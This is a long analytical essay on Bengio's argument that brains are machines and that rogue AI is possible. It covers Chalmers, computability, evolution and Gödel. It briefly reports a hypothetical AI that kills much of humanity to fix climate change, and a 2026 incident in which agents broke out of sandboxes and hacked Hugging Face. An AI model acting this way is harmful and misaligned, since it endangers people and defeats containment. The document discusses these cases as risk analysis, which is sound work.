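# The premise that the brain is a machine, and the shortened AI timelines of Bengio and Hinton

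## The argument and the terms it uses

The brain-as-machine premise is the claim that machines can have human-level intelligence because human brains are themselves biological machines. In May 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, made it the first hypothesis of an argument that people could build an AI system capable of catastrophic harm to humanity. That same year, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, cut their estimates of when such AI would arrive from many decades to between 5 and 20 years. A person can accept the hypothesis without the estimates, or the reverse, because the first concerns whether human-level AI is possible and the second concerns when it will arrive, although public debate tends to treat them together.

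### Three pioneers and their technology

Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. According to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, they won it for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing.

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, which aims to build a safer kind of AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Hinton spent most of his career at the University of Toronto and later worked at Google. In the 1970s and 1980s most AI researchers treated intelligence as logic and rules, while Hinton pursued large networks that learn patterns from experience, according to the profile in the National Academies'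 *New Heroes* (2026). In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that broke records in image recognition, and Google bought the company they formed around it.

LeCun, a professor at New York University, was chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta) when he won the award. He has since left for his own startup, AMI Labs. Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that he is working there on "world models", systems meant to learn how their surroundings behave, and that he regards today's chatbots as a dead end. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI.

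They share credit for deep learning. Engineers who use it build a neural network, which is a set of simple processing nodes in layers, and show it many examples instead of writing out rules for a task. Each connection between nodes has a strength, or weight, and whenever the network makes a mistake, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that in a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces. Researchers call the nodes "neurons", but the likeness to brain cells is loose. Bengio's premise does not depend on that likeness, because it concerns what brains are, and a machine could match a brain without resembling one.

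A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on such models. Developers train them in two stages, which Bengio described in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* in September 2026. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to imitate what humans write. In the second, reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, and behaviour becomes more likely if it scores well under the developers' scoring system and less likely if it scores badly.

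### Bengio's chain of steps

Bengio set out the core of the May 2023 post almost like a proof, with two definitions, two hypotheses and three claims.

| Step | Content | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Definition 1 | An AI system is potentially rogue if it is autonomous and its behaviour could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humans | – |
| Hypothesis 1 | Human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines | Consensus among biologists |
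| Hypothesis 2 | A computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass human intelligence | Technical advantages of computers |
| Definition 2 | An autonomous goal-directed entity sets its own goals, possibly as subgoals of human ones, and acts on them | – |
| Claim 1 | People could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and goal-directed | Hypotheses 1 and 2, Definition 2, existing training methods |
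| Claim 2 | Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere | Definitions 1 and 2 |
| Claim 3 | People could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know the principles for building superintelligence | Claims 1 and 2, the difficulty of alignment |

To support Hypothesis 1, Bengio reasons that if brains are machines, people who worked out the principles behind human intelligence should be able to build AI that is at least as intelligent. He writes that anyone who disagrees must either believe in some supernatural ingredient or reject computational functionalism, the view that intelligence consists in computations that do not depend on the material carrying them out.

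In Hypothesis 2, Bengio expects that a computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because computers can copy themselves, pool what the copies learn and take in far more text than any human could read. This conditional claim could be true even if nobody ever built such a computer. Hypothesis 1 is the reason to think that one can be built.

When Bengio turns to Hypothesis 2, he restates Hypothesis 1 as "we understand principles that can give rise to human-level learning abilities". This is a much stronger claim than the original, because the brain can be a machine even if its principles are unknown. The consensus among biologists is not evidence that anyone has found those principles.

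Claim 1 has a similar weakness. Bengio argues that engineers already know how to train goal-directed systems by reinforcement learning, so only superintelligence is missing, and he expects to get there with "some improvements" on existing pretraining. Whether those improvements are small or enormous is an engineering question that Hypothesis 1 doesn't help answer. The part about goals has held up better. In 2023 Bengio conceded that language models had "little or no agency" and could point only to Auto-GPT, a program that turned a chatbot into a crude agent. By September 2026 he could describe "agentic training" as a routine part of building a model, in which developers reward the model for completing tasks with software tools and in dealings with people.

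Claim 2 doesn't depend on either hypothesis, because it is only about what would follow if such a system existed. Bengio gives the example of an AI asked to fix climate change. It designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because its instructions were unclear about what counts as harm and humans are the main obstacle to the goal. He grants the objection that engineers may learn to align AI systems, which means making them reliably pursue what people intend. He answers that nobody has managed this yet, and that a slight misalignment could grow into a large one when the AI is much more powerful than the people around it.

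Bengio derives Claim 3 from Claim 1 and the observation that over two decades of safety research have shown alignment to be hard, so a failure to achieve it is clearly possible. He does not cite Claim 2 here, but the derivation needs it, because only Claim 2 connects a badly aligned superintelligence to the definition of a rogue one.

Bengio's conclusion is weaker than its tone suggests. He claims only that people *could* build a system that *could* behave catastrophically, and he says outright that he is not claiming anyone will. Claim 3 contains no date, only the phrase "as soon as", which ties the danger to a discovery that might come next year or never. Just afterwards, Bengio writes that knowledge of the recipe for a rogue AI "is only a matter of time, according to Claim 3". Claim 3 does not support that, because it covers only what people could do once they had the knowledge, not whether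 they will get it.

Bengio relies on scenarios outside the chain to move from "could" to "will". A person who wants to kill on a large scale might build a rogue AI on purpose. A company or an army trying to beat its rivals might build one by accident, if it gives a powerful system more autonomy and the system then pursues harmful subgoals. Competition might also gradually favour more autonomous systems, without anyone deciding on that result.

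A month later Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, put this part of the case into a formula. He invited experts to assign probabilities to four statements, all on the assumption that society and regulation do not change in relevant ways:

- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
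- C: given A, someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect humanity.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The square bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent once A holds. If, for illustration, A has a probability of 50%, B and C have 20% each and D has 90%, the bracket comes to 36% and the total to just under 2%. If D is 50% instead, the total is 9%. So two people who agree about brains and about how soon the technology will come can differ fivefold in their estimates of the risk because they disagree about defences. The arrival date enters the formula only through A.

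### Principle, practice and date

Statement A bundles together things that are better kept apart. Three questions about human-level AI are in play.

1. **Is it possible in principle?** It is if no law of nature or mathematics rules it out, whatever the cost or the time needed.
2. **Is it feasible in practice?** It is if people could build it with methods, data and computing power they can obtain.
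3. **When will it come?** An answer is a timeline, ideally a probability distribution over dates.

Anyone who gives a date for human-level AI assumes that it is feasible, and whatever is feasible is possible in principle. But feasibility does not imply any particular date, and something can be possible in principle without being feasible. For example, a computer could in principle play perfect chess by working through every possible game, but no computer that people could build would ever finish.

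Hypothesis 1 answers only the question of principle, and the 2023 estimates answer the question of date. The question of practice falls between them and needs its own evidence, but Bengio has not always separated the three clearly. In one FAQ answer, he grants that AI still lacks fundamental pieces but thinks current research might supply them within a few years (practice), puts superhuman intelligence 5 to 20 years away (date), and adds that there is "no evidence of inherent impossibility" in building machines as intelligent as humans (principle). A slide from a talk a year later, *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects*, separates them more clearly. Bengio (2024) first infers from brains being biological machines that there is "no reason to think we couldn't" build AI at least as intelligent as humans, then adds, as a further point, evidence that the field is advancing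 towards it.

In 2023, ChatGPT and its successor model GPT-4 prompted Bengio to shorten his AI timelines. They did little to settle whether the brain is a machine, since the answer to that question had not changed since 2020.

Much of the disagreement among the three laureates has also been about practice. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that Hinton thought the ingredients for human-level AI were probably already known, while he himself and LeCun thought that aspects of reasoning were still missing. Bengio said that all three nevertheless expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades. LeCun's present view that language models are a dead end is also about which method will work, and does not support the idea that brains do something no machine could do.

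### Human-level, superintelligent, rogue

**Human-level AI** is AI that is at least as good as humans at most cognitive tasks. Bengio defined it in nearly the same way in the Senate testimony. In the 2024 slides he gave much the same meaning to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which many writers use interchangeably with "human-level AI".

Bengio also co-authored a stricter definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the term "frustratingly nebulous" and proposes to define it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten areas worth 10% each and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. An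 AI with one such gap could pass a test of "most cognitive tasks" but would fail this one, which requires 100%.

**Superintelligence** is AI smarter than humans across the board, as Bengio put it in May 2023. In June he switched to "superhuman" for AI that outperforms humans on "a vast array of tasks", which is a weaker requirement. The July testimony defines superhuman AI as surpassing humans on most cognitive tasks, which barely differs from its definition of human-level AI.

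The loose use of terms also affects the dates. The June FAQ gives a range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence, and the July testimony gives nearly the same range for human-level AI. The two milestones would almost coincide if superhuman AI quickly followed human-level AI, as Hypothesis 2 suggests, but treating the ranges as one forecast assumes that hypothesis. It also makes it harder to tell what would count as the forecast coming true.

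A **rogue AI** is an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. Bengio's term is "potentially rogue AI", and the definition covers any system capable of such harm, even if it never causes any. Journalists use "rogue" more loosely. Forlini writes of a "string of rogue AI incidents" in 2026, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blames leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents, while Bengio looks for the cause in how developers train them. Neither the break-in nor its cause would settle whether those agents were rogue under Definition 1, because that depends on whether they could have done catastrophic harm.

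## How "the brain is a machine" leads to "a machine can match it"

Biologists who call the brain a machine usually mean only that it is a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in a law-governed way. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives this definition in *The Singularity* and says that every organ of the body appears to be such a machine. A thunderstorm is also a machine in this sense, but it doesn't follow that engineers can build one. Concluding that a machine can match the brain requires several more assumptions, which are easy to miss because people use the word "machine" at every step of the argument.

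### Four readings of the premise

| Reading | Claim | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The brain obeys physical law | Nothing outside nature steers it |
| Computable | A computer could calculate the brain's behaviour as closely as anyone likes | The physics at work in brains is computable |
| Affordable | A computer could do so with resources people can obtain | The details that matter are coarse enough to measure and cheap enough to run |
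| Achievable | People could get the brain's abilities by engineering or training, without copying it | Other designs have the same abilities, and people can find one |

The physical and computable readings are about what is possible in principle, and the other two are about what is feasible in practice. Bengio shifts among these readings. His evidence, that biologists agree brains are complex machines, supports the physical reading. He relies on the computable reading when he defends the hypothesis by appealing to universal Turing machines. His conclusion, that people who worked out the principles of intelligence should be able to build AI at least as intelligent as themselves, is the achievable reading.

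The claims get stronger down the table, except that people could build a machine with human abilities using a very different design even if simulating a brain stayed too expensive forever. The page *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Deep Blue, which found winning chess moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov.

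### From physics to computation

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. One table might make the device add two numbers, and another might make it sort words into alphabetical order. Turing also described a single device, which computer scientists now call the universal Turing machine, that can do the work of all the others if someone writes their tables on its tape. A laptop can similarly act as a calculator or a chess opponent, depending on the program in its memory.

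Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each proposed, in different terms, that such machines can compute everything a person could work out by rote with pencil, paper and fixed rules. This is the Church–Turing thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the arguments Church and Turing gave for it don't support claims about which physical systems a computer can simulate. So Bengio overstates his case when he calls computational functionalism "the basic hypothesis behind computer science and its notion of universal Turing machines". Computer science would still be sound if brains did something that no Turing machine could do.

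In 1985, Stephen Wolfram and the physicist David Deutsch independently proposed versions of a claim that does bear on brains. It is now called the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. For example, a program can calculate where a swinging pendulum will be a hundredth of a second from now, then a hundredth of a second after that, and so on. If the errors grow too large, shorter steps will shrink them. If the thesis is true, a program could also simulate a neuron, or a whole brain, to any desired accuracy. The simulation can't be perfect, because a pendulum's angle varies continuously and a Turing machine works with separate symbols. That should matter little for brains, since they keep working despite constant small disturbances.

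Nobody knows whether the physical thesis is true. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, distinguish several versions. They know of "not a shred of evidence" that even the strongest is false in the actual universe, but think it would be premature to call it true. In one of the exotic counterexamples they discuss, a computer on Earth runs forever while an observer flies into a rotating black hole. Time passes so differently there that the observer gets the result within an hour.

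Hypothesis 1 requires only that the brain is computable, not that all of physics is. Randomness in the brain wouldn't be a serious obstacle. No program could predict truly random events, but a program with a source of random numbers could still behave like a person, even if it couldn't reproduce exactly what a particular person would do at a particular time. Roger Penrose and others have argued that brains do something uncomputable, but this claim needs a specific argument about brains, and general doubts about whether all of physics is computable aren't enough to support it.

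Piccinini, in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, defends a modest version of the thesis, on which a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical system *computes*. That covers the brain only if the brain computes, which is part of what people dispute. The bolder thesis applies whether or not the brain computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) notes that people ordinarily class raindrops with the things that don't compute, yet a program can simulate a falling raindrop. A program could likewise simulate a brain even if the brain doesn't compute.

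None of this shows how much computation it would take to simulate a brain. A separate conjecture, the extended Church–Turing thesis, concerns efficiency. In one version, if some device can solve a problem in T steps, a Turing machine can solve it in at most T^k steps, for some fixed k. Quantum computers may turn out to be a counterexample. But even if the conjecture is true and k is only 2, a job that takes the device a million steps could take the Turing machine a trillion. Whether simulating a brain is practical depends on how much of the brain's detail matters to its intelligence, which can't be determined from theorems about Turing machines.

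### Whether the material matters

A critic may say that simulating a brain doesn't produce thought, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. The usual reply is multiple realizability, the thesis that very different physical things can have the same mental state. Similarly, a spring with a bar and a box with a trapdoor are both mousetraps because they both catch mice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967. Mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ a great deal, so pain is unlikely to be identical with any one kind of brain state. Functionalists concluded that pain is whatever state is caused by injury and in turn causes crying out, nursing the wound and wanting relief. Computational functionalists add that this pattern of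 causes and effects is a computation. To take a simple example, Searle observes in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that he and a digital computer can carry out the same algorithm for long division, though he does it consciously and the computer does not.

This evidence for Hypothesis 1 is better for some abilities than for others. We can observe both neurons and chips doing arithmetic and playing chess. Putnam suggested that octopuses and silicon androids might feel pain, but the androids were imaginary, and Bengio needs the step from other nervous systems to silicon. Some philosophers doubt even the animal cases. Jaegwon Kim and John Bickle point out that neuroscientists routinely assume the underlying mechanisms are continuous across species, which would be odd if the same mental states arose in radically different ways in different animals.

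Putnam later used multiple realizability to argue against functionalism, on the grounds that two systems can share a mental state while in different computational states. If so, having a particular belief isn't the same as running a particular program. This doesn't seem to weaken Hypothesis 1 much, since it suggests that more kinds of system could have the belief.

### Bengio's two ways out

According to Bengio, anyone who rejects Hypothesis 1 must either believe in a supernatural ingredient or reject computational functionalism. This is a nearly correct account of the objections to the claim that a machine could in principle match the brain, but it doesn't clearly cover people who think the mind involves something nonphysical but natural. Chalmers is sympathetic to some views of this kind about consciousness. He regards the strong version, in which nonphysical processes affect what the brain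 does, as perhaps the most important remaining objection, but thinks there is little evidence for it. He adds that even if it were true, engineers might be able to emulate or create those processes.

Rejecting computational functionalism also weakens the argument less than Bengio implies. Suppose Penrose is right that the brain exploits quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that people might then build a device that exploits the same processes. The device would be an artificial system with human-level intelligence, though not a computer in the usual sense, so the core of Hypothesis 1 would still hold. Hypothesis 2 might be harder to defend, because it relies on digital computers easily copying and sharing what they have learned, and nobody knows whether such a device could do the same.

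Another dissenter, John Searle, accepts that a computer can simulate the operations of a brain but denies that this would be enough for a mind. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, so well that outsiders think the answers come from a native speaker. Searle holds that nothing in the room understands Chinese. He counts as rejecting Bengio's statement of functionalism because it includes "even our consciousness". But someone can agree with Searle and still expect a machine to do whatever a brain can do, so his objection is no reason to worry less about what a machine might do.

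Bengio omits the most ordinary way to reject his conclusion. A critic can accept that the brain is physical and that its intelligence is a computation, and still doubt that people will manage to reproduce it. The computation may require too much computing power, or evolution may have found it by luck that engineers can't repeat. This critic agrees that a machine could match the brain in principle, but disagrees with Bengio that people should be able to build such an AI once they know the principles. This objection doesn't require invoking the supernatural or giving up functionalism.

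### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers published a more careful version of the inference 13 years before Bengio's post. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is roughly human-level AI, and by "before long" he means within centuries. The argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
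3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Premise 1 is the physical reading, and Chalmers rests it on what biology and physics have found so far.

Premise 2 claims both that a computer could simulate the brain and that people will have the resources to do so, and the second claim has less support. Chalmers bases the first on the assumption that people can simulate microphysical processes, and hence any machine made of them, arbitrarily closely. His only support for the second is that science in general keeps progressing with no obvious limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answered objections about the brain's complexity with a rough schedule: good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, another century for any internal structure still missing, and a third for the body and its surroundings.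 He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

Premise 3 is true almost by definition. Chalmers uses "emulation" to mean simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. For this argument he also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which is how he avoids Searle's objection. The conclusion therefore covers only what the emulation does and leaves open whether it is conscious, but behaviour is the right thing to measure when assessing danger.

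In the 2010 paper, Chalmers limits the "defeaters" in "absent defeaters" to things that stop intelligent beings from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. A nuclear war would be a defeater, but a law of physics that made emulation impossible would not, because people would then never have had the capacity. This definition rules out the broader reading in a 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking, which reported on an earlier talk and took the phrase to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". That reading would make the argument empty, because it would claim only that AI will come unless something prevents it.

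The argument still has a weakness. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a shortage of resources might or might not count as a defeater, and in his later reply he lists resource limitations among the defeaters. If cost is a defeater, an emulation too expensive to run is not a counterexample, and the conclusion shrinks to "there will be AI before long unless it costs too much", which would leave feasibility in practice as open as before.

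In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He accepted a version of the brain-as-machine premise as strong as Bengio's and drew a forecast in centuries from it, so something other than the premise led Bengio and Hinton to forecast between 5 and 20 years.

### Three routes from brain to AI

Emulation is the route that depends most on the brain. People would need to scan a brain in enough detail and run the result, but they wouldn't need to understand it. Whether anyone can do this depends on measurements and computing power. Emulation also gets only part of the way to the superintelligence in Bengio's Claim 1. Chalmers notes that it is not obviously an "extendible" method, because past a certain point, copying a person more faithfully doesn't make the copy more intelligent. To go further, people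 would have to run the copy faster, run many together, modify it, or learn from it how to build something better.

Bengio's route is instead to discover the principles behind intelligence and build something new on them. Hans Moravec, an early advocate of this kind of reasoning, drew a comparison with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before any engineer achieved it. The comparison is fair, but the existence of brains doesn't guarantee that the principles of intelligence are few and simple enough for people to find, just as the existence of birds didn't guarantee this for flight. Bengio says that researchers already have "many clues" but lack the inductive biases that evolution built into the brain, which are assumptions that help it learn from limited experience.

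Engineers may not need to find all the principles themselves. Igor Aleksander objected to Chalmers that designing a mind greater than the human one would require a complete psychology of humans. Chalmers answered that machine learning could produce such a mind without one, since people would supply only a learning algorithm and the rest would come from training. This also weakens the link to the brain, because a trained system may do what a brain does by means that no brain uses. In that case, the best evidence that the method works is the performance of the systems it produces.

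The last route is to repeat what evolution did. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles, that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long, and that they therefore will unless something prevents them. Engineers also have some foresight, which evolution lacked, and more power available. Bengio points out that the brain had to evolve to run on about 12 watts, whereas a cluster of 10,000 AI chips draws around a million watts, so engineers can try designs that need more energy than an animal could get from food.

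In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate two arguments from evolution. In the first, engineers rerun evolution on computers. In the second, evolution's success shows that the problem can't be very hard, so clever people will probably solve it somehow.

The literal version needs too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that up to about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any one time in all animals, including insects. Simulating that many through a billion years of evolution, in one year of running time, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s (basic arithmetic operations per second), depending on the detail in each neuron. The lower figure looks like a slip, because the least demanding neuron model they mention needs about one operation per second per neuron, which gives 10³⁴. The most powerful supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶, and they calculated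 that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

Engineers could take shortcuts, since they would not need to evolve a metabolism or an immune system and could select for intelligence directly, which nature never did. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether these shortcuts would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and whether the literal version works depends on that number.

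### The selection effect and what survives it

Both versions assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom show that its evolution on Earth, the only planet anyone has been able to study closely, is much weaker evidence for this than it seems. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone able to consider the question would live on a planet where it had evolved. Observers would find intelligence in their past whether it was likely or extremely unlikely to evolve, so they can't use that finding to infer which was true.

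How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. On heads, God creates 10 people in numbered rooms; on tails, 1,000. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms on heads but only 1% are on tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

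Under self-indication, one's own existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be vastly more observers if it did. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will be reluctant to draw such strong conclusions about biology from reasoning alone. Self-sampling on its own doesn't support this inference, so anyone who relies on it has to look for evidence free of the selection effect.

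They find some in traits that evolved more than once. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, however unlikely that was, but it need not have evolved in any other. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from humans, and crows and elephants later did so on their own branches. So evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system can't be fantastically unlikely.

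Timing also gives evidence about how many wildly improbable steps our evolution took. If many people each had an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we looked only at those who succeeded, the really hard locks would each have taken about the same time on average, however hard they were, and about that much time would tend to be left at the end. Earth probably has around a billion habitable years left, out of some 5.5 billion, which is too long for a history with hundreds of such steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight, with at most one in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

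The evolutionary argument still supports a limited conclusion, that getting to human intelligence was probably not absurdly hard once nervous systems existed. Nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin may have been that hard. There could also be a difficult step between a crow and a person, and octopus brains might work in a way that doesn't scale up. Chalmers accepted enough of this that he relied mainly on emulation and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

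That was the right retreat, because the selection effect doesn't weaken the other two routes. It concerns how hard intelligence was to find. However lucky that was, working brains now exist, and people can study or copy them without needing the same luck.

### Who agrees with what

Bengio says there is "general consensus" in the scientific community on Hypothesis 1, but he cites no survey. Existing surveys mostly cover different questions, and they show how much agreement drops as the claim gets stronger.

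Philosophers are the best-surveyed group. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the answers of 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited. On the mind, 51.9% accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32.1% towards non-physicalism. *What philosophers believe* (2021), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, gives narrower results from the same survey. On consciousness, 33% were functionalists, 22% dualists and 13% identity theorists, who equate mental states with brain states. On Searle's room, 18% thought it understands Chinese and 67% thought it does not.

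These figures show that computational functionalism about *consciousness* is not a consensus, at least among philosophers. They are much weaker evidence about views on intelligence. Chalmers is sympathetic to dualism but still thinks that the weight of evidence favours a mechanical brain and that human-level AI is probably possible, so someone can give a non-physicalist answer without rejecting Hypothesis 1. The blog's author also suspects that a survey of scientists would find a higher share of physicalists.

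Few people who study the brain openly dispute the physical reading. The neuroscientist Christof Koch calls the brain "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), and the physical reading requires only that the brain be matter. Whether the brain is a *computer* is a separate question. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*, writes that computational neuroscientists have assumed that it is for 70 years, and worries that Turing's notion of computation is too narrow for living things that keep changing their own surroundings. *The brain is a computer is a brain* (2021), an essay addressed to neuroscientists, calls the comparison their field's most controversial metaphor.

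That quarrel is partly about words. To a theorist, a computer is anything that carries out a certain kind of formal procedure. To most other people it is the machine on the desk, which the brain plainly doesn't resemble much. The brain isn't much like an artificial neural network either. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Bengio can accept all of this, because a brain doesn't have to be a computer to be computable, just as a raindrop doesn't.

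Neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone could copy a brain. *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* describes a survey of 312 neuroscientists that included a question about emulating a whole brain from preserved tissue. The median estimate was around 40%, according to Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*, and the answers varied widely. Some of the doubt must be about preservation, since a brain could be computable and still not survive the process in usable form. Even so, the typical respondent, an expert on the organ that Bengio's argument starts from, thought such a copy was less likely than not.

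## Objections to the premise and what each would show

Objections to the premise that the brain is a machine have different implications for AI. Some critics deny that any computer could do everything a human mind does. Others accept that a computer might perform as well as a person but deny that it would understand anything or be conscious. That objection doesn't affect Bengio's argument, which depends only on the machine's performance. Still others accept that intelligent machines are possible in principle but argue that people will never build one, because brains are too complex to model or human behaviour is too hard to learn.

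### Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) gave the best-known argument that minds can do something no computer can. He started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved 30 years earlier about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. For any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in this system". If the system proved that sentence, it would contradict itself. So a consistent system can't prove the sentence, which makes the sentence true.

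Lucas applied this to machines in five steps:

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has a definite stock of starting assumptions and types of operation.
2. Someone with enough time and paper could write these out as the axioms and rules of a formal system. The statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of that system.
3. If the system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
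4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So a mind can do something that this machine can't. The same goes for any other machine, and therefore no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas points out that giving the machine the missing sentence as a new axiom produces a different machine, with its own Gödel sentence. Even if programmers add a rule that generates an endless series of Gödel sentences, the enlarged system has another one outside the series.

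The argument fails at step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If human mathematical reasoning were itself a consistent formal system of this kind, people could not use it to prove its consistency either. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, adds that a system that captured human reasoning might be as complex as the brain, and that there is no reason to think anyone could tell whether it was consistent by examining it.

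Lucas knew that his argument requires people to be consistent. Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people are inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem wouldn't apply because an inconsistent system can prove anything. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct once they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent system would assert anything. He also thought that people have to assume their own consistency to think. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that having to assume something doesn't make it true. Mathematicians have accepted falsehoods for long periods. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and 11 years passed before Percy Heawood found the error.

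C. H. Whiteley used the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula" to show that people have blind spots like the machine's. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. Few would conclude from this that Lucas was a machine and other people were not.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument. He first argued that people could check the system's axioms and rules one by one, because nobody's reasoning rests on rules they find fundamentally dubious. Chalmers objects that this works only for programs that resemble a logic textbook. A neural network or a simulated brain takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians could translate it into axioms and rules, but a single "rule" might then be about as complicated as the whole network.

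Penrose also had a second argument, which Chalmers thinks is much better because it doesn't require anyone to inspect the system. Suppose I know that my reasoning is captured by some system F. I know my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so I know F is sound. I also know that F′ is sound, which is F plus the statement "I am F". So I can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But since I know that I am F, my reasoning is now equivalent to F′, which can't prove that sentence. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that I am not F.

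Chalmers thinks the argument fails because it assumes that a reasoner knows its own reasoning is sound. He shows that even a reasoner who is certain only that it is consistent runs into a contradiction, without any assumption about machines. If a reasoner can do basic arithmetic, draws simple inferences and knows what it believes, Gödel's technique yields a sentence G equivalent to "I do not believe G".

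1. If the reasoner believed G, it would believe that it believed G. From G itself it would also infer that it did not. Its beliefs would then be contradictory.
2. The reasoner can follow step 1, so it knows that if it is consistent, it does not believe G.
3. It is certain that it is consistent, so it concludes that it does not believe G.
4. That conclusion is equivalent to G, so it now believes G, and by step 1 its beliefs are contradictory.

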